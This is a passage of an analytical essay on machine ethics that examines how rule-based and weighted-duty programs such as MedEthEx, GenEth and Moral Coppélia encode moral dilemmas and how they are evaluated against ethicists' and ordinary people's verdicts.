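# Computational models of moral decision-making: what rule-based and logic-based agents can and cannot capture

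## Moral decision models and the two things they are tested against

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy in which researchers build programs that choose or judge actions on moral grounds. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 48 such systems, the earliest from 1994. They include programs that advise medical staff, control cars and robots, and compare cases in engineering ethics. Most use rules or principles that their builders wrote in, and the most common technique is some form of logical reasoning.

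The core of such a system is a moral decision model. Someone describes a situation in words, and then usually a person encodes the description, which means turning it into numbers or formulas that the program can reason from. The program also needs a list of the options open to whoever has to act. From all this it computes a verdict, which may be a single best option, a ranking, or a label such as "permissible". Only 27% of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues classified process their input automatically, and the rest require a user to prepare at least some of it by hand.

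Encoding a moral problem for a program takes a good deal of moral thinking. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who could stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) points out that the student had already decided that his mother and the Free French mattered, and that eating French cheese or wearing a uniform did not. Anyone who encodes his case for a program must make that selection first. If the program receives one number for filial loyalty and another for patriotism, a person has already done part of the moral reasoning.

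### Prescribing and describing

A prescriptive model is meant to determine what ought to be decided, and it succeeds if its verdicts are right, or at least defensible. A descriptive model succeeds if it predicts what people actually judge or choose. The same program can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

In *Moral Coppélia* (2014), Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues report "a comment increasingly heard" that rational and logical approaches to moral decisions miss much of what humans actually choose. According to this comment, such approaches are "prescriptive models for formal ethical committees rather than descriptive of human behavior". The criticism carries some weight because Pontier and colleagues had built such a system themselves, a reasoner for medical dilemmas, and added emotion to it in response.

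Still, the remark combines two claims. The first is that logical models fail to predict ordinary people. The second is that they give the answers a committee would give, which would make them committee-style models, meaning prescriptive models built to reach the verdicts of a formal ethics committee or a panel of ethicists. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a model could match neither ordinary people nor a committee. A model written in logic also need not be prescriptive, since a logician can write down the rules that people seem to follow, including bad ones.

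### Duties that can lose

A program that reasons from duties needs some account of what to do when two duties conflict. Several builders of such programs took theirs from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then found that he could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He would break it because he thought relieving distress was "more of a duty" in those circumstances, not because it would produce more good. As evidence, he said that if keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do exactly equal good, he would still keep the promise, which would make no sense if only the amount of good mattered.

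Ross called the obligations in such a case prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. His provisional list had seven: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). He thought non-maleficence more binding than beneficence, since we do not generally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five of the seven as basic, leaving out justice and self-improvement.

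Ross thought that we find out which duty wins by studying the situation until we form a considered opinion, and he added that "it is never more" than an opinion. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) write in *Deontological ethics* that he denied there is an algorithm. He was not entirely consistent about this, because he also wrote of "the greatest balance" of prima facie rightness, which suggests a sum. A program must have an algorithm, so the programmer has to supply the one that Ross said he could not find.

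The simplest model is a weighted sum. Suppose a program gives fidelity a weight of 2 and beneficence a weight of 1, scores each option on both duties, and adds the weighted scores. Keeping the appointment scores +1 on fidelity and breaking it scores −1. If the person encoding the case rates the accident as grave, keeping the appointment scores −3 on beneficence and going to help scores +3. The totals are then 2 − 3 = −1 for the appointment and −2 + 3 = +1 for helping, so the program recommends helping. If the encoder rates the accident as minor, the beneficence scores are −1 and +1, the totals become +1 and −1, and the program recommends keeping the appointment. Both verdicts look sensible, but the rules and weights were the same each time, so the difference came entirely from a rating that a person entered.

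Fixed weights also face a philosophical objection. Shelly Kagan called it the "additive fallacy" to assume that a factor which counts a certain way in one comparison must count the same way in every other. The standard illustration comes from James Rachels. In one case, a greedy cousin drowns an unconscious boy in the bath; in the other, he stands by and lets the boy drown. The two acts seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the general distinction between killing and letting die has no moral force. That does not follow, since the distinction might matter a great deal in other settings. A program with one set of weights for all cases relies on the same assumption. The weights may hold steady enough within a narrow domain, such as one recurring kind of medical decision, but this would need to be shown.

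Principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed in the 1970s, is a theory of medical ethics similar to Ross's. It weighs four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), Beauchamp described them as firm obligations, not "mere rules of thumb", that give way only when another obligation overrides them. He also rejected any fixed ranking of the principles. When they conflict, people balance them or make them more specific. For example, a physician who both treats and studies the same patients owes them care and owes future patients knowledge. A more specific rule could allow the physician to do both only after telling the patients about the double role and any conflict of interest in it.

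K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, whom *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, objected that no moral theory ties the four principles together, so they yield "no unified guide to action". Beauchamp would reply that every field requires judgment. That may be good enough for a doctor, but it doesn't tell a programmer what to write. Any program that ranks the four principles or weights them numerically contains a moral theory that goes beyond Beauchamp's, and citing him does not justify the extra part.

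### The trolley and the footbridge

Research on how people make moral decisions has relied heavily on two invented cases. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. Pontier and colleagues repeat the usual summary that most people would throw the switch and most would refuse to push.

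The summary is only partly reliable. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% endorsed it in the footbridge case. In all 42 countries, more people accepted the switch than the push. The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are less reliable than the ordering. A descriptive model that always answers "no" for the footbridge matches the textbook account but mispredicts about half of the answers in this sample.

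People answer the side-track and footbridge dilemmas differently, though both trade one life for five. Pontier and colleagues call the two dilemmas logically identical and look to emotion to explain the difference. But the dilemmas are identical only if the encoding records little more than the number of deaths. Awad and colleagues list two further differences. On the side track, the one death is a side effect of saving the five, while on the footbridge it is the means of saving them. Pushing also takes personal force against the victim. If the encoding includes either difference, a purely logical model can distinguish the cases without representing emotion.

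The word "descriptive" is also ambiguous, because a model could describe what people would do, what they think is permissible or what they expect others to accept. A model that predicts one of these may miss the other two. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, cite an earlier experiment in which 85% of people, averaged over two dilemmas, said that they would act, though only 65% thought acting was permissible. Jiang and Harvey then asked 94 English participants to estimate how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. These estimates were higher than the participants' own stated likelihood of acting.

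### Rules written in and rules learned

Developers can build moral content into a program top-down or bottom-up. In a top-down design, they write the rules in, drawing on a philosopher's theory, a professional code or a statute. This makes the program's behaviour predictable, but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that translating human knowledge into code can lose or distort it. In a bottom-up design, the program learns from cases that people have already judged, so it may learn the wrong rule or make mistakes on cases unlike those it learned from. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million human annotations, as its example of bottom-up design. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches, for instance by fixing a list of duties in advance and learning their weights from examples. They made up a little under a quarter of the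 systems in the survey.

Whether a model is top-down or bottom-up does not determine whether it is prescriptive or descriptive. A program that learns from the verdicts of ethicists is bottom-up, but its builders may well intend it to be prescriptive. A program with hand-written rules copied from psychological findings is top-down but descriptive.

### Matching experts and matching the public

Researchers usually test prescriptive models by checking whether they agree with experts. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) summarises the "ethical Turing test" proposed by Michael Anderson and colleagues, in which a machine and an ethicist respond to the same dilemmas and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. Researchers test descriptive models against the answers or choices of ordinary people.

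Predicting how people judge moral dilemmas is a different task from giving the right answers. People's answers shift with the order in which the dilemmas are presented. A good descriptive model should reproduce this shift, but a prescriptive model should not, because the order has no bearing on what is right. Professional philosophers show the same effect, which is one reason to doubt that expert verdicts are a reliable standard. The public is also seldom unanimous. If 81% would throw the switch, a model with a single output can match the majority but cannot represent the other 19%. And wherever ethicists and the public disagree about a case, a program that gives one verdict must fail one of the two tests, so a system that did both jobs would need two outputs and a way to keep them separate.

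The is-ought gap, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume, underlies this. Facts about what people do or believe do not logically entail what anyone ought to do without a further premise that contains an "ought", such as "one ought to do what most people approve of". That premise is hard to defend. Tolmeijer and colleagues recall that until about 150 years ago, there was broad agreement across considerable parts of the world that slavery was acceptable. Pontier and colleagues object on similar grounds to a program that learned its ethics from the web, because it copies average human conduct, "misbehavior included". The gap also applies to expert verdicts, though people notice it less there. A verdict from a panel of ethicists is also a fact about what certain people think, and it supports a conclusion about what is right only with the added premise that the panel tends to get such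 cases right. Moral opinion can still count as evidence. Ross treated the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, to be given up only when they clash with convictions that survive reflection better. But his approach also relies on a premise about whose judgment to trust, and a score for agreement cannot establish that premise.

More than half of the systems in the survey had no evaluation or only an informal one, and the field has no shared benchmark. When builders report that a system matches what it was tested against, the value of that result depends on the answers to four questions.

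1. Who encoded the situation? If the builders chose the numbers and already knew the expected verdict, the encoding may contain the answer, and the match then says little about the rules.
2. Which cases set the parameters? Training cases fix a system's rules or weights, and test cases, kept back until afterwards, check them. With a handful of verdicts and a few adjustable weights, a good fit to the training cases is easy to get.
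3. What would a baseline score? A baseline is the score of a trivial rule on the same test. If "do nothing" is the expected answer in eight cases out of ten, a program that always answers "do nothing" gets 80%, and a model that gets 85% has added very little.
4. Whose verdict counted as correct? It might be one ethicist, a hospital committee, a court or a majority of paid volunteers, and a match with the volunteers is no evidence of what the committee would have decided.

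## MedEthEx and GenEth: rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

MedEthEx is a program that advises health-care workers on a single type of dilemma, and it is small enough to check by hand. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built it with the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and with Chris Armen. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the simpler program they started with, Jeremy, which follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action affects, the user enters how pleasant the effect would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. But utilitarianism would allow killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject, so the team turned to Ross's prima facie duties. Since Ross gave no procedure for settling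 conflicts between duties, they decided to have a program learn one from cases that ethicists had already judged.

The dilemma they chose begins when a patient who is competent to decide refuses a treatment that would do him good. The health-care worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Of the four duties in principlism, the program uses non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, and leaves out justice. The team counts even a competent patient's decision as fully autonomous only if he understands his situation, no outside pressure such as a lack of money forces his decision, and his judgment is free enough of the effects of pain, medication and irrational fear.

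Trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. On non-maleficence, accepting scores −2 if severe harm will probably follow, −1 for some harm and 0 for none, and trying again gets the opposite score. Beneficence is scored the same way, based on the improvement in quality of life that the patient would miss. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases.

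Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. In the first, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die, and the right answer is for the doctor to accept the refusal. In the second, a patient refuses a drug because of false rumours about it. His decision is less than fully autonomous, but the drug would only relieve some symptoms of a passing virus, so little is at stake and the doctor should again accept. The third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is healthy. The fourth refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth because depression has persuaded him that he is destined to be an outcast. In both cases the doctor should try again.

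### From four verdicts to a rule

The program learns from differences between scores. In the antibiotic case, the scores for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy are (−2, −2, +2) for accepting and (+2, +2, −1) for trying again. Subtracting the second set from the first gives (−4, −4, +3).

The learning method is inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. It needs positive examples, for which the rule must hold, and negative examples, for which it must not. Each training case supplies one of each, since swapping the two actions turns a right preference into a wrong one. From four cases and their reversals, MedEthEx learned to prefer one action to another if at least one of these clauses is true of the difference (written Δ) between them:

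1. Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

Under this rule, the health-care worker should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if accepting it would bring any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it.

The first clause is an example of trumping, in which one consideration settles a case whatever the weight of the others. A fully autonomous refusal stands even if the patient will die. This is hard to capture with a weighted sum, because autonomy would have to outweigh death in one case but be outweighed by a minor harm in another. Anderson and Anderson (2014) recall in *GenEth* that the team had formally proved that linear weights on the duties are insufficient.

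The learned rule also gives the expected answer in the 14 cases that the team held back, but this is much less impressive when compared with simpler rules. "Always accept" gets 11 of the 18 cases right, and "accept if and only if the decision is fully autonomous" gets 16. The second rule fails only where the refusal is less than fully autonomous, no harm threatens, and the lost benefit is small or nil. One of its two failures is the virus patient, whose case was used in training, so it gets 13 of the 14 unseen cases right. The one it gets wrong involves a treatment that would neither prevent harm nor do any good.

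The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues say reflect a general consensus. They also point out that the rule supports Ross's view that non-maleficence carries more weight than beneficence. That reading is fair, but the rule mostly shows that these ethicists agree with Ross.

### How GenEth builds a principle

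MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale. GenEth, which the Andersons presented in 2014 and published again in a journal in 2018, builds both as an ethicist enters cases. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists four steps in the method: finding cases on which people agree, working out the relevant features and duties, deriving a principle that balances the duties, and building that principle into a system.

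A feature is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm, and an integer records how far it is present or absent. Each feature has a matching duty either to maximise it or to minimise it. GenEth infers which duty applies from the ethicist's verdict. If a feature is present in the preferred action, the duty is to maximise it. An action is a tuple (an ordered list) of scores, one for each duty. A case is the preferred action's tuple minus the other action's.

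A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each of which puts a lower bound on every difference. With *m* duties and *n* clauses, action *a*₁ is at least as good as *a*₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ).

GenEth starts with a single clause in which every bound is as low as the scale permits, so the principle ranks every action at least as high as every other. It then raises the bounds until no negative case satisfies the clause. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds a second clause with minimal bounds and raises those too. It continues until the clauses cover all the positive cases and none of the negative ones.

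Sometimes an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. GenEth detects the contradiction, and an ethicist who stands by both verdicts has to add a feature or widen a scale until the cases differ. This is a sensible way to find out what the ethicist is responding to, but it also means that the ethicist changes the encoding until it fits the verdicts.

### Six driving cases

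Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with a car that can take control from its driver. The car has five duties to maximise: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The differences below are listed in that order.

| Case | Situation | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead; driver moves into a clear lane | Leave driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
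| 2 | Driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | Driver brakes for a hay bale; the car close behind will hit him if he brakes suddenly | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | Driver goes far over the speed limit with no apparent excuse | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
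| 6 | Person ahead; driver cannot change lanes and has not braked | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

After case 1, the principle is simply Δautonomy ≥ −1, which favours leaving the driver alone. That is wrong for case 2, so GenEth revises it to "Δlane ≥ 1, or both Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1". Case 3 already fits. Case 4 does not, and after it the principle has three clauses:

- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δcollision ≥ 1
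- Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −3

This four-case principle gives the wrong verdict on both of the last two cases. In case 5, it leaves a reckless driver in control. In case 6, it lets the driver hit the person, because leaving the driver in control scores (0, 0, 2, 0, −2) relative to taking over, which satisfies the third clause, while taking over satisfies none. GenEth corrects both errors only because the ethicist enters both cases.

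From all six cases, GenEth derives five clauses:

1. Δlane ≥ 1
2. Δcollision ≥ 1
3. Δharm prevention ≥ 1
4. Δspeed limit ≥ 1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1
5. Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed limit ≥ −1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1

Clause 1 covers case 2, clause 2 covers case 4, clause 3 covers cases 3 and 6, clause 4 covers case 5, and clause 5 covers case 1. This traceability is one of the system's strengths. If a car takes over because of clause 4, its designers can point to the clause and to the speeding case behind it, which they could not do with a set of numerical weights. Anderson and Anderson summarise the principle informally: staying in lane matters, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

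### A conflict that the six cases left out

Suppose that a car can avoid hitting an object only by seriously harming a person. Compared with hitting the object, swerving scores +2 on preventing collisions, −4 on preventing harm and 0 on the other duties, or (2, 0, 0, 0, −4). Swerving satisfies clause 2, which requires only a collision difference of at least 1 and sets no limit on harm. Compared with swerving, hitting the object scores (−2, 0, 0, 0, 4), which satisfies clause 3. Under the principle, each action is at least as good as the other, so the two are equally acceptable.

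That verdict comes from the way GenEth learns, not from an ethicist. GenEth keeps each bound at its minimum until a negative case requires a higher one, and none of the six cases required a choice between preventing a collision and preventing harm to a person. Only case 4 involved both, and there taking control was better on both counts. GenEth's guarantee that a principle is complete and consistent covers only the training cases.

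Such ties are common. On the scales set by the six cases, the five differences can combine in 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 ways. The principle holds in both directions for 12,995 of them, or 71%. Many of these combinations would never arise on a road, but the figure gives some idea of how much six cases leave undecided. The MedEthEx team, by contrast, could check all 18 possible cases of its dilemma.

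The ties also interfere with ranking. Anderson and Anderson want a system to sort its possible actions from best to worst, which requires a transitive principle: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Take three actions that differ only in their scores for collision and harm. A scores (0, −2), B scores (−1, 1) and C scores (0, 0). The principle ties A with B and B with C but ranks C above A, so no ordering of the three is consistent with it.

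Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle comes from relatively few cases and expect more cases to refine it. If an ethicist entered the swerving case, GenEth would have to add a limit on harm to clause 2. The software also suggests what kind of case might help. But someone has to supply the verdict for every conflict that matters, and in driving, a missing verdict may concern whether to hit a person.

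### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with their Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's answers with an ethicist's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the system in 123 of 140 responses (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

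One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any one question, so six questions had two. The outside ethicists therefore split two against two on those six. A majority of them agreed with the system on the other 22 questions, whereas a majority of all five agreed with it on all 28.

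About 60% of the questions were training cases. When an outside ethicist agrees with the system on a training case, this confirms that the Andersons entered a common verdict. It is not evidence that the principle generalises, because GenEth guarantees the right answer on every case it has learned from. The test cases do bear on generalisation, but the driving domain had only two. One described a driver "mildly exceeding the speed limit", a less serious version of case 5, and the other was case 4 without the car behind. Neither resembled the kind of conflict that the principle cannot resolve.

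The 88% also has no baseline for comparison. Guessing would get about half of the questions right if each offered two options, as the dilemmas do. The rule "always take control" gives the right answer in four of the six driving cases used for training. The system almost certainly did better than such rules overall, but a reader cannot tell by how much.

Of the four domains, the second drew the most disagreement. It concerns whether to reconsider a refused treatment, the same dilemma MedEthEx addressed. In 2006, the team had chosen medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in other areas of applied ethics. Anderson and Anderson now suggest that the domain is too sensitive for an autonomous system, and they take comfort from the clearer consensus in the other three. They also expect to raise agreement by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features "more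 pointedly". Rewording might clear up misunderstandings, but it might equally lead respondents to see each dilemma as the Andersons had encoded it, which would raise agreement without improving the principle.

### Relying on ethicists' intuitions

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), build on the Andersons' work and agree that a machine should follow explicit principles, but they object to deriving those principles from ethicists' intuitions. People's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant cues, and Hooker and Kim argue that professionals are not much better. Their evidence about professionals is indirect, because the review they cite covers whether ethicists live by their beliefs, not how reliable their intuitions about cases are. Hooker and Kim also find it odd to base machine ethics on human intuition when one reason for building autonomous vehicles is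 to take fallible human judgment out of driving.

Hooker and Kim's most telling example concerns how the Andersons score actions. A patient declines to take a drug on time and loses only a little comfort as a result, and a reminder system must either notify the overseer or not. The Andersons' approach scores notifying as (0, 1, −2) on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and not notifying as (0, −1, 2), so the system should not notify. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying violates autonomy at all. They hold that one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with something the other plans to do, and that the patient's wish to keep the overseer from being told is a preference rather than a plan. They looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification of the Andersons' scoring and found only its two authors' opinion.

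If both options score 0 on autonomy, notifying is better for the patient's comfort and equal on everything else. Yet both notifying, with a difference of (0, 2, 0), and not notifying, with (0, −2, 0), satisfy the second MedEthEx clause, so the rule treats them as equally acceptable. None of the 18 original training cases had options that scored the same on autonomy. The Andersons' verdict therefore depends entirely on the −2 for autonomy, which came from the same experts whose verdicts the system was supposed to learn from.

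A further objection from Hooker and Kim seems to me to fail if it is aimed at the learned principles. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please 10,000 shareholders, and argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. That would be true of a weighted sum, but a principle made of clauses can let autonomy decide the case however large the benefit is, as MedEthEx's first clause does.

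Hooker and Kim would derive a machine's rules from the requirement that reasons for action be consistent. A shoplifter who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails their test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone with those reasons stole. They add two principles: respecting other people's plans, and maximising utility among the actions that remain. Together these favour notifying the overseer. If the patient would lose privileges that he planned to use, Hooker and Kim would require his informed consent beforehand.

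This removes the panel of ethicists, but the encoder still has a great deal to decide. Consider an ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. His plan passes the consistency test if his reasons mention the boss, because few drivers would ever be in that position, but it fails if his reason is only that he needs to be on time. Hooker and Kim insist on the most general description that is true of his reasoning. They accept that a human must find it, and they regard finding it as a judgment of fact. I doubt it always is, since people often have no settled answer about which details of their situation mattered to them.

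The Andersons answer the objection that experts disagree by arguing that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely differ. They expect consensus in most areas where autonomous systems will work, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists do differ, GenEth can show whether they disagree about the features of a case, the degrees of those features or their weights. Hooker and Kim respond that a machine may have to choose in such cases, and that not choosing is also a choice.

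The answer is more convincing for a car in traffic than for an adviser like MedEthEx, which can hand a hard case back to the user. But to do that, the system must be able to identify hard cases, and a finished principle contains no record of how many ethicists supported each clause. Anderson and Anderson mention that they might attach a probability to clauses according to the size of the consensus. Without something like that, GenEth cannot distinguish the six questions that divided the outside ethicists from the other 22. The answer also leaves the problem of encoding unsolved, because a panel can agree unanimously on a score that has no good argument behind it.

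### GenEth as a benchmark

The Andersons also used GenEth to develop a principle for a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in elder care. Other researchers have mostly treated GenEth as a point of comparison. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, 2024) call it an important early system and credit it with producing explicit principles, which their own method cannot do. They object that GenEth usually sorts actions into only five degrees for each feature, that it cannot learn from inconsistent verdicts until someone removes the inconsistencies, and that it is "flat", meaning that every consideration is of the same type.

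Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate what a flat system misses with a promise to your mother to eat a piece of cake yourself. If she releases you from the promise, the release cancels a reason for eating the cake but is not a reason against eating it. An ethicist using GenEth could record this only by changing the score for promise-keeping by hand, so the ethicist would be doing the reasoning while encoding the case. Alcaraz and colleagues represent such cancelling facts explicitly, along with facts that strengthen or weaken a reason, and use a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best guesses) to find numerical weights for all of them.

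With 50 considerations and 200 training cases, their program got between 90% and 95% of 300 unseen cases right, depending on how it combined the weights. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after they replaced the answers in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones. However, a program that gave every consideration the same weight and learned nothing scored between 62% and 73%, so a good part of the success came from the structure that the program received as input. A computer also generated the cases from a random network of considerations and hidden weights, and no ethicist judged any of them. The experiment shows that a program can recover weights when the verdicts were produced by weighing reasons, but not whether ethicists reach their verdicts that way.

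## A weighted-duty reasoner, first alone and then with emotion added

MedEthEx and GenEth express their principles as clauses because fixed weights on the duties could not reproduce the ethicists' verdicts. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, returned to weights because they wanted a moral reasoner that would connect easily to their existing model of emotion, which works by multiplying and adding. The reasoner, later named Moral Coppélia, first had to match the verdicts of medical ethicists, which was a prescriptive test. Its builders then added emotion and personality for a descriptive test, in which it had to match ordinary people, including people tempted to commit a crime.

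### Duties as goals

The model of emotion, Silicon Coppélia, simulates an agent that forms feelings about the person it deals with and pursues its own goals. Each goal has an ambition level between −1 (strongly unwanted) and 1 (strongly wanted). The agent also has beliefs, on the same scale, about how much each action would help or hinder each goal. It multiplies belief by ambition to get the action's expected utility for that goal. If an agent wants company with an ambition of 0.8 and believes that staying at home hinders this at −0.5, staying at home has an expected utility of −0.4 for that goal.

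The moral reasoner treats duties as goals and adds up the results:

Morality(action) = the sum, over all duties, of belief(action serves the duty) × weight(duty)

Autonomy has a weight of 1, non-maleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52. The order comes from a consensus in medical ethics that the Andersons had reported, and it matches the rule that MedEthEx learned. Under that rule, any harm can justify challenging a refusal, whereas a loss of benefit can do so only if it is severe, so Pontier and Hoorn ranked non-maleficence above beneficence. They do not explain why they chose 0.74 and 0.52 rather than other values in the same order.

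They describe the total as an estimate of the action's effect on utility in the world. They argue that duties are a good shortcut for a utilitarian. Killing one person to save five looks like a gain of four lives, but people who could do it without feeling that it was wrong would probably find other killings more acceptable too. Utilitarians have long defended moral rules in this way. However, the clinical cases do not test the idea, because their encodings cover only the patient.

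### Six refusals

All six cases pose MedEthEx's dilemma of whether to accept a patient's refusal or try again to change his mind. Pontier and Hoorn took the verdicts from the same book by Buchanan and Brock. The bracketed scores in the table are for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, in that order, and the last two columns give the weighted sums.

| Experiment | Refusal | Ethicists' verdict | Scores for trying again | Scores for accepting | Sum for trying again | Sum for accepting |
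|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-saving antibiotic, refused from an irrational fear of medication | Try again | (−0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, −1, −1) | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 2 | Life-saving antibiotic, refused because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | (−0.5, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | 0.76 | −0.26 |
| 3 | Antibiotic against mild complications, refused because of the same beliefs | Accept | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.13 | 0.37 |
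| 4 | Relief for some symptoms of a passing virus, refused because of false rumours | Accept | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Chemotherapy that would add a few months, refused by a patient who denies having cancer | Try again | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 6 | Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, refused out of depression | Try again | (−0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, −1) | 0.02 | −0.02 |

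The published totals differ from these by up to 0.04 in four of the experiments, which changes no verdict.

The sum gives the ethicists' answer in every case except Experiment 2. There it favours arguing with the religious patient by 0.76 to −0.26.

### Why no weights fit

Better weights would not have helped. Write *a*, *n* and *b* for the weights on autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. In Experiment 2, accepting scores *a* − *n* − *b* and trying again scores −0.5*a* + *n* + *b*. Accepting comes out ahead only if

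*n* + *b* < 0.75*a*.

In Experiment 5, trying again scores −0.5*a* + 0.5*n* + 0.5*b*, and accepting scores the same with the signs reversed. Trying again comes out ahead only if

*n* + *b* > *a*.

The weights for non-maleficence and beneficence would have to add up to less than three quarters of the autonomy weight and also to more than all of it, which is impossible if no weight is negative. The two conditions conflict because the religious patient has twice as much at stake as the cancer patient on both non-maleficence and beneficence, while the autonomy difference between the two options is only one and a half times as large.

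The other four cases also limit the weights. Experiment 6 requires *b* to exceed half of *a*, and the chosen 0.52 barely does, so the two options there end up 0.04 apart. Experiment 4 requires *b* to be smaller than *a*, and Experiments 1 and 3 require *n* + *b* to be between 0.5*a* and 1.5*a*. If Experiment 2 is set aside and *a* is 1, any weights work as long as *b* is between 0.5 and 1 and *n* + *b* is between 1 and 1.5. Setting *n* to 0.9 and *b* to 0.55 would have worked as well as 0.74 and 0.52, so the cases give little support to the exact figures.

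Pontier and Hoorn cite and agree with the MedEthEx project's earlier finding that linear weights are not expressive enough. They were almost bound to reach the same finding, because each of their scores is half of what MedEthEx's scales would give. They attribute the scores to Buchanan and Brock but, as they report it, the bioethicists judged only that some of these refusals were "less than fully autonomous". A programmer chose to put such a refusal exactly halfway up the scale.

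The proof depends on how partial autonomy is scored. Suppose that accepting a less than fully autonomous refusal scored 0.2 on autonomy instead of 0.5, and that trying again scored −0.2, on the grounds that it is less serious to press someone who is confused or misinformed. With every other score unchanged, weights of 1, 0.45 and 0.25 then give the ethicists' answer in all six cases. In Experiment 2, accepting wins by 0.30 to 0.20. The same weights also give MedEthEx's answer in all 18 of its possible cases. So the verdicts rule out a weighted sum only when combined with one particular way of scoring partial autonomy, for which nobody has given an argument.

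### A bonus for full autonomy

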